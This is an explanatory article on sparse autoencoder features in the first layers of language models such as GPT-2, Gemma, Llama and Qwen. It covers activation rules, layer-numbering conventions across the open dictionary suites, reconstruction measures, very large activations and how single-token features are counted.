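# What Sparse Autoencoder Features Look Like in the Earliest Layers of Language Models, Across Model Families

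## Sparse autoencoders, depth and the kinds of feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one in more readable terms. For every piece of text it processes, a language model computes a long list of numbers at each layer. A single number in this list seldom has one clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model encodes more distinct pieces of information than the list has numbers, so it spreads each piece across many numbers that also help encode other pieces.

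An SAE is meant to undo this packing. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of numbers from the few features that apply. Researchers have published dictionaries for every layer of several open models, including OpenAI's GPT-2 small, EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's Gemma 2 and 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In the first layers, many features track a single word, and some track much more than that. The proportions depend on the model, how the dictionary was made, and what counts as "one word" or "abstract".

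### One token through a transformer

A model given the sentence "She sat on the river bank" first splits it into tokens from its vocabulary, which are mostly words or pieces of words. It then looks up the token " bank", which includes the leading space, in its embedding table and gets a vector of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small or 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. The table has only one entry for " bank", so the vector is the same whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. At this stage, GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position.

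The result is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Block 0 adds to it twice. In the attention step, the model compares a query computed from " bank" with keys computed from " bank" itself and from each earlier token, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mixture of those tokens' values. Here information about " river" can reach " bank" for the first time. Then the MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, processes the sum and adds a further vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps, with normalisation left out, roughly as

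$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

and the next block repeats them on $h_{\text{new}}$. Nothing erases the embedding outright. The stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far, and in the early layers that sum is still fairly close to the embedding.

Before block 0, a feature can therefore depend only on the token and, in GPT-2, its position. After block 0, it can also depend on the surrounding text. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single attention layer and a single MLP, and their SAE found features for DNA sequences, Arabic script and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). This shows that a first block can compute such features. But that model had only one block, and a deep model such as Gemma or Llama can compute them in later blocks, so its first block may not do the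 same.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE works at one site, meaning one exact place in the model, such as the residual stream after block 0. It takes the activation vector $x$ from that site and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Its output $f(x)$ has one entry per feature, which gives the feature's strength on this token and is zero when the feature is inactive. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up the active features to form a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$, the direction it contributes when active. There are usually many more features than entries in $x$. For example, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses GPT-2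 small dictionaries that have 24,576 features, while $x$ has 768 entries.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, where $S$ is either the sum of the feature strengths (the L1 penalty) or the number of active features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that without the sparsity penalty, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything. With the L1 penalty, designers usually also fix every decoder vector at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the vectors to compensate, without reducing the number of active features.

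The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active, and the published dictionaries differ on it.

- ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves the rest alone, so that sparsity has to come from an L1 penalty, which also pushes down the strengths of features that ought to be on.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to GPT-2 small and GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest entries on each token and needs no penalty.
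- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ tokens during training, and switches to one fixed threshold afterwards.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, keeps an entry only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and its penalty counts active features directly.

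A dictionary's L0 is the average number of features active on one token, and is unrelated to layer 0. The number can vary widely between tokens. Under BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues found that it ranged from one to more than 80, with the start-of-text marker at the low end.

A toy case makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose the residual stream has three entries and the dictionary five features, with decoder vectors

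$$d_1=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0),\quad d_2=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8),\quad d_3=(1,0,0),\quad d_4=(0,1,0),\quad d_5=(0,0,1)$$

Let feature 1 stand for the token " bank" and feature 2 for talk of landscape. At " bank" in the river sentence the activation vector is $x = (3.1,\,5.2,\,1.5)$, and before $\sigma$ the encoder gives the five features the values 5.0, 2.0, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.1. TopK with $k=2$ keeps the first two. JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.5 does the same, while ReLU would let the stray 0.3 through. With $b_{\text{dec}}$ at zero, the two active features give

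$$\hat{x} = 5.0\,d_1 + 2.0\,d_2 = (3.0,\,5.2,\,1.6)$$

which misses $x$ by a squared error of $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. Features 3, 4 and 5 could rebuild $x$ perfectly, with strengths 3.1, 5.2 and 1.5, but those strengths sum to 9.8 and not 7.0. Under an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$ the pair costs 0.37 and the perfect trio 0.49, so training favours the pair. In a sentence about a loan, feature 2 would be off. Before block 0 it would be off in the river sentence too, because nothing about " river" has arrived yet.

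### Five types of feature and two senses of "abstract"

Most of what researchers have found in early layers fits one of five types.

- A single-token feature is active almost only on one vocabulary item and its spelling or inflected variants. Bricken and colleagues found one for the token " P", the first piece of words such as " Pattern", which seemed to be active on every instance of it.
- An n-gram feature is active on a particular short sequence of tokens. Gao and colleagues discuss one that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".
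- A positional feature depends on where a token stands in the text and not on which token it is. A feature active on the third token of every document, whatever that token happens to be, would qualify.
- A token-category feature is active on many different tokens with a common property that each shows on its own. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list one with the label "Two-digit numbers in the 10-20 range".
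- A context feature depends on the meaning of surrounding text beyond the last few tokens. The DNA feature of Bricken and colleagues belongs here: "CAT" can be part of a gene sequence or an ordinary word in capitals, and only the text before it settles which. The feature may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence and come on later.

People call both token-category features and context features "abstract", but the difference between them matters a great deal in the early layers. A token-category feature may track something quite sophisticated, but in principle a list of vocabulary items could replace it. For example, "14" is a number between 10 and 20 in any sentence, and a feature for tokens that start with S, an example Barez and colleagues use, doesn't depend on neighbouring tokens either. The embedding table can therefore supply such features before any attention has run. A list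 of tokens can't replace a context feature, because the same token must activate it in one text and not in another. Token-category features are therefore unsurprising in layer 0, and a report of abstract features there is much more interesting if they are context features.

Some features don't fit neatly into one type. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "the" in mathematical prose, and in one of their larger dictionaries more than a hundred features responded mainly to "the", each in a different setting. Strictly these are context features, because whether they are active depends on the topic, but classifying them by their most frequent token would group them all under "the".

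Dictionary size can also change a feature's type. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had a plain " P" feature, while a larger one instead had many features for " P" in different contexts. According to Barez and colleagues, the opposite can also happen, and a feature that mixes the two kinds of "bank" may split into detectors for the bare token in any context.

### Firing density and share

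"Density" has two meanings in this literature, and the two can give opposite results. Firing density is the fraction of tokens on which a single feature is active. Bricken and colleagues plotted the firing densities of all the features in a dictionary and often found two clusters. In one example, features in the first cluster fired on about one token in 100,000, and nearly all of them were interpretable. Those in the second fired on about one in ten million, and almost none were interpretable.

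The other meaning is the share of a layer's features that belong to a given type. Cho and colleagues call this prevalence.

A hypothetical dictionary of 10,000 features might contain 9,000 single-token features for uncommon words, each active on one token in 100,000, and 20 features that are each active on half of all tokens. Single-token features make up 90% of this dictionary, but an average token activates only 0.09 single-token features, compared with ten of the 20 frequent ones. Counting the features in the dictionary and observing which are active on a page of text would therefore give very different descriptions, both correct.

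The firing densities of all features add up to L0, so a dictionary with 16,384 features and an L0 of 100 has an average firing density of about 0.6%. This is one of the standard settings in Google's second suite for Gemma, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The training method can affect how densities spread around the average. Training for that suite includes a second penalty specifically on features that are active very often, which would at least partly explain any shortage of such features.

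### How features get their labels

Features have no labels after training. To find out what a feature tracks, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, collects the passages that activate the feature most and looks for what they have in common. A dictionary typically holds 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), which is too many to label by hand, so language models now do most of the labelling.

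In the basic procedure described by Peng and colleagues, a model compares texts where the feature has high values with texts where it has low values, and labels the feature with the concept that distinguishes the first group. A model then uses only this label to mark which texts contain the concept. The label's score measures how closely these marks match the feature's activity.

The weak point is the choice of passages, because the strongest examples can make a broad feature look like a one-word feature. The mathematical "the" feature is most active on "the", but it is also active on "special" and "this" where a noun phrase follows. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would label it "the". For the Arabic-script feature, 98% of the tokens that strongly activate it are in Arabic script, but only 25% of those that barely activate it are. The choice of examples also affects formal detectors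 of single-token features, including the main one in Cho and colleagues, because they too start from the twenty most strongly activating tokens.

A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues note that the explanation "stop" scores highly for the "don't stop" feature, because it covers every case in which the feature is active and random test passages seldom contain the word in other phrases. An n-gram feature is then mistaken for a single-token one. High scores can mislead in other ways. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features with label scores above 0.9 that stayed inactive on new text written to activate them, though for three of them the cause may be the way the new passages began. One label may also fit many features, a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) discusses. The hundred-odd features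 for "the" are a likely example.

Newer labelling methods are meant to correct for this. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. It then tests the label on random negatives and on harder ones, where the feature is off but another feature with a similar decoder vector is on.

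Gao and colleagues use a more mechanical check that doesn't rely on English labels. They take a passage that activates the feature and cut tokens from the front until they have the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation. They then replace each remaining token in turn with padding to see which ones matter, and insert padding at the start to see whether absolute position matters. If one token is enough, the feature is a single-token or token-category feature, and substituting other tokens shows which. If the feature needs two or three particular tokens, it is an n-gram feature.

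## The open suites and what each calls layer 0

The open suites do not all train their first-layer dictionaries at the same site, and the site determines which of the five types of feature a dictionary can contain. Six of the suites have a dictionary for every layer of at least one model. The earliest of these, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), has twelve dictionaries. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) followed with more than 400 for Gemma 2, and *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) with 256 for Llama 3.1 8B. McDougall and colleagues then covered Gemma 3.

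Alibaba's Qwen models have two suites. The Qwen Team built *Qwen-Scope* (2026) mostly on base models, which have not been trained as assistants. He, Wang and colleagues built the other, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, on the instruction-tuned versions. In their paper, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they promised to release the weights within months.

| Suite | Models covered at every layer | Sites | Features per dictionary | L0 | Activation rule | Training text | Layer numbering |
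|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | Residual stream before each block | 24,576 | 12 to 71, depending on layer | ReLU with L1 penalty | OpenWebText | From 0; layer 0 is the embedding |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Residual stream after each block; attention; MLP | 16K and 65K (2B), 16K and 131K (9B) | Several per layer | JumpReLU | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text | From 0; layer 0 is after block 0 |
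| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream after each block; attention; MLP | 32K and 128K | 50 | TopK in training, then JumpReLU | SlimPajama | From 0; layer 0 is after block 0 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Residual stream after each block; attention; MLP | 16K and 256K | Targets of 10 and 100 | JumpReLU | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text | From 0; layer 0 is after block 0 |
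| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | TopK | Qwen's in-house pretraining data | From 1 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B (8B: layers 0 to 8 only) | Residual stream after each block; attention; MLP | 16K and 65K (1.7B), 16K (4B), 65K (8B) | Targets of 80 and 160 | JumpReLU | FineWeb-Edu | From 0; layer 0 is after block 0 |

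Attention and MLP dictionaries each reconstruct the output of one component, so a suite that covers the residual stream, attention and MLP has three different layer 0 dictionaries. The residual stream after block 0 still includes the token's own embedding, while the attention output includes the current token only to the extent that the token attends to itself. A count of single-token features at one site may therefore not hold at another. The attention site also varies, since Lieberum and colleagues take the output of the heads before the final linear map, and He, Wang and colleagues take it after.

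The suites also differ in how they treat features that are active very often. He, Shu and colleagues aimed for fewer than 2% of the features in each dictionary to be active on more than a tenth of tokens. McDougall and colleagues could remove such features entirely with a strong enough frequency penalty.

### Before or after the first block

Bloom's set is the clearest exception to the usual layer numbering. Its configuration files list the site as "resid_pre", the residual stream before the block, so its layer 0 is the sum of GPT-2's token and position embeddings, before any attention or MLP output is added.

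The numbers in Bloom's post fit this. Dividing the total feature strength on a token by the number of active features gives an average of about 0.37 at layer 0 and 2.8 at layer 1, and the average stays between 2.4 and 2.9 from there up to layer 9. So the first block of GPT-2 small adds a great deal to the residual stream, although much of this may still depend only on the current token, since the MLP works on each position separately.

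Lieberum and colleagues also count from zero, but their layer 0 is the first block, and its residual-stream dictionary reads the stream after that block's MLP. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen3-Instruct SAE use the same convention. He, Shu and colleagues describe Llama Scope's L31R dictionary as reading activations just before the final normalisation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, so L31R comes after the last block and L0R comes after the first.

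The Qwen-Scope paper numbers the layers of Qwen3-1.7B from 1 to 28 and describes the inputs as residual-stream activations for each layer, but doesn't specify whether they come from before or after the block. Layer 1 could therefore be either the bare embedding or the output of the first block, which would correspond to layer 0 in Gemma Scope. Anyone with the files can test this by passing rows of Qwen's embedding table through the first dictionary. A dictionary trained on embeddings should reconstruct them well, while one trained on the first block's output probably won't.

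The residual stream before one block is the same vector as the stream after the previous block, so Bloom's layer 1 corresponds to layer 0 in Gemma Scope, and his layer 2 to layer 1. For example, a "fairly typical" layer-2 feature in his post activates on the token "c" where the tokenizer has split a word beginning with that letter. It would be a layer-1 feature in Gemma Scope's numbering.

Even with the numbering corrected, the models differ in depth. One block is a twelfth of GPT-2 small but only a forty-second of Gemma 2 9B. Computation that GPT-2 small has to do early can happen in later blocks of a deeper model.

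### What a dictionary of the embedding can contain

The difference in site settles part of the question before anyone looks at a feature. Let $E(t)$ be GPT-2's embedding of token $t$ and $P(p)$ its embedding of position $p$. The input to Bloom's layer-0 dictionary is

$$x = E(t) + P(p)$$

The strength of every feature therefore depends on $t$ and $p$ alone.

An n-gram feature for "don't stop" would have to be active on " stop" in "We don't stop" and inactive on " stop" in "We made him stop". None of these features can do that, because " stop" is the fourth token in both sentences. $E(t)$ and $P(p)$ are therefore the same, so $x$ is the same and every feature has the same strength. The same argument applies to a context feature, with two long documents in place of the two sentences.

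GPT-2 has 50,257 vocabulary entries and 1,024 positions, so Bloom's layer 0 has about 51 million possible inputs, none of which contains anything about neighbouring words. A wider dictionary, a different penalty or more training text therefore wouldn't produce n-gram or context features there. Their absence is no evidence about what GPT-2 has learned, and it doesn't conflict with finding such features at layer 0 of Gemma Scope.

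Single-token, token-category and positional features remain possible, as do mixtures of them. Labels can still suggest that a feature depends on other tokens. The token " Francisco" nearly always follows " San", so nearly every passage that activates a feature for it will contain "San Francisco", and a labelling model may well label the feature with the whole phrase. Replacing " San" with another single-token word would not change the feature's activation, which shows that it is a single-token feature.

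Bloom's layer-0 dictionary also has too few features to give every token its own. About 80% of its 24,576 features are ever active, or roughly 19,700, while the vocabulary has 50,257 entries. The dictionary therefore has to describe many tokens by combining features, even though its input contains only token and position information. It uses about 12 features per token on average.

After block 0 the restriction no longer applies, but how many n-gram and context features a dictionary then has is a matter for counting.

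### How well the first layers can be rebuilt

The suites report two main measures of reconstruction quality. The first, variance explained, compares the reconstruction's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation vector. The second is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. A reconstruction can score well on the first and poorly on the second, because a small error may affect information that later layers use.

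Bloom reports both measures for every layer of GPT-2 small. The model's loss without any replacement is 3.3. Selected layers, in Bloom's own numbering, look like this:

| Layer | Variance explained | L0 | Features ever active | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.15% | 12.24 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 98.37% | 14.68 | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 98.07% | 18.80 | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 96.97% | 25.75 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
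| 4 | 95.77% | 33.14 | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 6 | 93.90% | 49.68 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.05% | 71.10 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 93.30% | 59.16 | 100% | 3.57 |

The embedding is the easiest site to reconstruct, followed closely by the stream after block 0. The column for active features also matters when counting feature types. If 40% of all layer 0 features were single-token features, they would make up 50% of the features that are ever active. At layer 6, the two percentages would be the same.

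He, Wang and colleagues report a less even pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. Reconstructions of the residual stream preserve most of the model's performance in the first two layers, do much worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually improve from layer 5 to layer 27. MLP outputs follow the same pattern, so they think it comes from the model and not from one site. They suggest that the earliest layers hold simple local features and that layers 2 to 4 are a transition in which features mix more. GPT-2 small may have a similar dip, since its loss rises to 3.48 at Bloom's layer 3 and falls back to 3.44 at layer 4, but that difference is small.

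For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues plot curves for layers spaced across the 2B and 9B models and describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying. They report no separate early stage like the one in Qwen3. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss added by the reconstructions grows with depth. Across the four kinds of dictionary that He, Shu and colleagues compare, the added loss is roughly 0.09 to 0.21 at layer 7, 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15 and 0.3 to 0.54 at layer 23. Explained variance doesn't fall over the same layers, going from about 0.64–0.71 at layer 7 to 0.68–0.76 at layer 23.

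The Llama Scope figures for explained variance are also on a different scale from the others, because He, Shu and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared length of the activation vector without first subtracting the average vector. If the average vector accounts for half of the squared length, an error equal to 20% of the variance is 10% of the squared length, so the usual formula gives 80% and theirs gives 90%.

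### Why L0 is a poor guide to depth

L0 in Bloom's set rises almost sixfold between layer 0 and layer 9, partly because Bloom used the same L1 coefficient at every layer while activation vectors get longer with depth. If every vector doubles in length, the squared error quadruples but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the penalty has half its former weight relative to the error. Bloom credits Georg Lang with pointing this out. Some of the rise may also reflect later layers holding more information about each token. Variance explained falls with depth despite the extra active features, so later layers are probably harder to describe, but L0 alone doesn't show by how much.

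Lieberum and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the activations to a mean squared length of one at every layer and site. They note that the lengths can otherwise differ by several orders of magnitude.

The comparison does not work at all with TopK. A Qwen-Scope dictionary with $k=50$ uses at most 50 features per token at every layer because its designers chose that number. If every token uses all 50, the average firing density is also the same at the first and last layers. A bare embedding that needed only a dozen features would usually get 50 anyway. The target L0s in Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen3-Instruct SAE have a similar effect on the average, although individual tokens can still use more or fewer features.

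Llama Scope is a partial exception. He, Shu and colleagues trained its dictionaries with TopK, then replaced TopK with a threshold that lets through 50 features on average over the training text. That average can change on other text, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports L0s between 29 and 35 for Llama Scope dictionaries on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens.

Comparing the error across layers at roughly the same L0 is fairer, but this works only if the error measures the same thing at each layer.

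### Very large activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become enormous on a few tokens, usually including the first. Early MLPs write these values, and later attention heads direct surplus attention to those tokens. Because variance depends on squared size, a handful of such tokens can account for most of the variance in a layer, nearly all of it along a single direction.

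An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and still do poorly on everything else. If the direction holds a fraction $w_1$ of the variance, and the error along it is negligible, the unexplained fraction of the rest is larger than the reported figure by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

When $w_1 = 0.97$, the factor is 33. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that newly trained dictionaries for the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance overall but leave 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

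This problem affects published suites less, depending on which tokens their makers left out. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the start-of-text marker from training. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position reduces the main direction's share of variance from about 97% to 3%. The Qwen Team removed activations with extreme norms, which it saw most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so its dictionaries fail on those activations. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, one dictionary reconstructs the activations from the full text slightly worse than always guessing the average would. Excluding the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms from the test reduces the unexplained variance to 24%.

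The same tests give comparable figures for several suites. In this table, the Qwen3-8B rows leave out those extreme activations.

| Model and dictionary size | Layer | L0 | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16K | 6 | 76 | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| | 12 | 82 | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| | 22 | 72 | 24.8% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 16K | 7 | 58 | 6.1% | 13.0% |
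| | 13 | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| | 22 | 62 | 20.0% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32K | 6 | 31 | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| | 16 | 32 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| | 27 | 29 | 42.0% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, 64K | 7 | 50 | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| | 18 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| | 30 | 50 | 28.4% | 30.8% |

The usual score for Gemma 3 1B gets much worse between layers 13 and 22, but the score barely changes when the main direction is excluded. The same is true of Gemma 2 2B between layers 12 and 22. In both models, the earliest layer in the table really is easier to reconstruct than the later ones. This is not the case for layer 6 of Llama 3.1 8B.

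None of these layers is among the first few. The earliest one in the paper is layer 3 of Pythia-1.4B, where the main direction already holds 94% of the variance. Bloom's layer 0 can't have the problem in this form, because no MLP has run yet. The very large activations appear somewhere between those two points, which could also explain the dip in Qwen3-1.7B. He, Wang and colleagues describe no filter for extreme activations, and their variance scores for the residual stream stay high in layers 2 to 4 while the model's performance suffers. Doubling the target L0 improved performance but barely changed variance explained. A dominant direction could produce both results. Nobody has tested this in Qwen3-1.7B, for instance by repeating the measurements with that direction removed.

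Very large activations have less effect on a count of feature types. In the middle-layer dictionaries that *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines, between 38 and 106 features help reconstruct the main direction, about 1% of the features that are ever active. But on tokens with very large activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B point at least partly along that direction.

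## Single-token features counted in six models

Cho and colleagues counted single-token features among 3.9 million dictionary entries from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE dictionaries with example activations and machine-written labels. The six models are GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek trained further to reason step by step. The GPT-2 dictionaries are Bloom's, so layer 0 is the bare embedding in GPT-2 but comes after the first block in the other five models.

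In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found 364 single-token features across twelve layers, most of them (331) in layer 0. That is still surprisingly few for a layer with 24,576 features whose input contains only a token and its position. The count is low mostly because of the rules for what counts as a single-token feature.

### Three rules, applied to "follow"

The main detector applies three rules to a feature's 20 most strongly activating tokens, the maximum number that Neuronpedia's interface returned.

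The first uses the gap ratio, which compares the two highest activation values $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

The second uses lexical purity, the fraction of the 20 slots that hold the most frequent token, ignoring capital letters and leading spaces:

$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

The third, the complete-word rule, requires the top token to begin with a space, which marks the start of a word in GPT-2's vocabulary. A feature counts if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token passes this rule.

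One of the paper's layer 0 examples is a feature for "follow" with a gap of 0.40 and a purity of 1.00. If its highest activation were 10, the second-highest would be 6, because (10 − 6)/10 = 0.40. The purity of 1.00 means that all 20 slots hold a form of the word, including "Follow", "follows", "followed" and "following". Only 12 were needed. The token " follow" also passes the third rule because it starts with a space.

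The feature's purity is 1.00 only because the code merges words with the same stem, such as "followed" and "following". The formula merges only tokens that differ in case or spacing, so it would give a lower purity.

It is less clear what a slot is. If each slot is a place in a text, the gap rule would reject the simplest features of GPT-2's layer 0. A feature for " follow" alone has nearly the same strength wherever the word occurs, because only the position embedding changes, so the gap between its top two values would be near zero. If each slot is a different vocabulary item, the gap compares " follow" with the next form of the word, which makes more sense. This second reading also fits the paper's average profile better, in which the strength of single-token features falls to about 0.3 of the maximum by the tenth slot. The number of slots also seems to vary, since seven of the eight purities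 in the list of examples, such as 0.81 and 0.87, are not multiples of 1/20.

### What happens when the rules are relaxed

Cho and colleagues call their thresholds conservative and report how the GPT-2 total changes with other settings. They give each total as a percentage of 24,576, the number of features in one layer, although the total comes from all twelve layers. The table also gives the share of all 294,912 features.

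| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Complete-word rule | Features | As % of one layer | As % of all twelve layers | Label contains the top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.4 | No | 12,847 | 52.3% | 4.4% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% | 81% |

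Single-token features make up 1.35% of the features at layer 0 (331 of 24,576) and 0.12% of those across the model. The paper's headline figure of 1.48% is not the share for any layer.

The count falls from 7,171 in the second row to 364 in the fourth, mostly because of the complete-word rule. With the gap and purity thresholds held fixed, that rule removes 3,863 of 4,227 features, or 91%. The gap threshold of 0.3 is not very strict on its own. In the paper's simulation of random activation profiles, the 99th percentile of the gap is 0.77, so random profiles can easily exceed the threshold.

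The labels suggest that the 3,863 excluded features are about as good as the ones that remain. A label contains the feature's top token for 61% of all 4,227 features and 64% of the 364 that remain, so the rate among the excluded features must also be about 61%. The rate is 8% among the features that Cho and colleagues class as polysemantic, meaning active on several unrelated things. Many of the excluded features are presumably for pieces of words, which are also vocabulary items. The rule also removes features for some whole words, such as "Follow" without a leading space, as it appears at the start of a line. Neuronpedia shows a layer 0 feature for this token, and one of its labels describes commands to follow people on social media.

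Matching labels to tokens is a rough test because the result depends on which model wrote the label. Neuronpedia has two labels for another feature in the same dictionary. GPT-3.5 Turbo described the feature as "phrases that describe the subsequent action or sequence of events", and GPT-4o mini described it as instances of the word "follows". Only the second label contains the token.

The total of 364 also depends on the data export. Cho and colleagues exported the GPT-2 data again with ten slots per feature and found 219 single-token features using the top five slots, 171 using seven and 164 using all ten. More slots should generally lower the count, because each is another chance for an unrelated token to appear, yet the original export with 20 slots gives 364. Cho and colleagues note that the two exports are not on a common scale. The choice of export probably changes the total by a factor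 of two or more.

The reported percentage also rises with dictionary size, from 0.8% in a GPT-2 dictionary with four times as many features as the model has dimensions to 1.48% in one with 32 times as many. The number of single-token features therefore grows about fifteenfold while the dictionary grows eightfold.

### A second detector with a ceiling

The activation rules find almost nothing in Llama Scope, which Cho and colleagues attribute to its conversion from TopK to a threshold. For the layer counts in Gemma and Llama they use a different detector, which needs no activation data. It computes the cosine between a feature's decoder vector and the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest cosine becomes the feature's target, and the gap formula is applied to the two highest cosines instead of the two highest activations. A feature counts if

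- its gap is above the 99th percentile for its layer,
- its highest cosine is above 0.2, and
- its target is not whitespace or a special token.

The " follows" feature roughly illustrates the calculation. Neuronpedia lists how much the feature's decoder vector raises each token's output score. The two highest values are 3.80 for " follows" and 1.79 for "follow". GPT-2 uses the same table for input embeddings and output scores, so these values are closely related to the cosines. Using them in place of the cosines would give a gap of (3.80 − 1.79)/3.80, or 0.53.

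The percentile rule limits the count, because only 1% of a layer's features can be above its 99th percentile. A Gemma dictionary with 16,384 features can therefore yield at most 164, even if every feature in it is a perfect single-token feature. The limit is 246 for a GPT-2 layer and 328 for a Llama layer.

| Layer | GPT-2 small (activation rules) | Gemma-2-2B (alignment) | Gemma-2-9B (alignment) | Gemma-3-1B (alignment) | Llama-3.1-8B (alignment) |
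|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 331 | 82 | 76 | 89 | 280 |
| 1 | 17 | 156 | 105 | 59 | 328 |
| 2 | 4 | 157 | 134 | 56 | 295 |
| 3 | 3 | 149 | 133 | 64 | 292 |
| 4 | 2 | 141 | 157 | 109 | 290 |
| 5 | 2 | 134 | 150 | 142 | 248 |
| 8 | 1 | 118 | 141 | 150 | 53 |
| 11 | 0 | 110 | 112 | 144 | 36 |
| Last | 0 | 101 | 141 | 119 | 1 |
| All layers | 364 | 2,626 | 3,759 | 3,206 | 2,872 |
| Ceiling per layer | none | 164 | 164 | 164 | 328 |

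DeepSeek-R1-8B has between 3 and 321 per layer under the same detector.

The counts can't support the contrast Cho and colleagues draw between GPT-2, where they say single-token features concentrate in layer 0, and Gemma-2-2B, where they say the features are spread out. The alignment detector could not have produced the count of 331 features in GPT-2's layer 0. It returned 220 for the one GPT-2 layer they used in their ablation experiments. In Gemma-2-2B, the counts for layers 1 to 3 are between 149 and 157, close to the ceiling of 164, so the true numbers could be much higher and could differ greatly between layers. The count for Llama's layer 1 is exactly at its ceiling.

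These counts measure how many of the 1% of features with the largest gaps also pass the other two conditions. At layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, only half do. The rest either don't point strongly enough at any token or point at whitespace or a special token. This could mean that layer 0 has fewer single-token features than layer 1, or equally that the first block moves token information away from the embedding directions.

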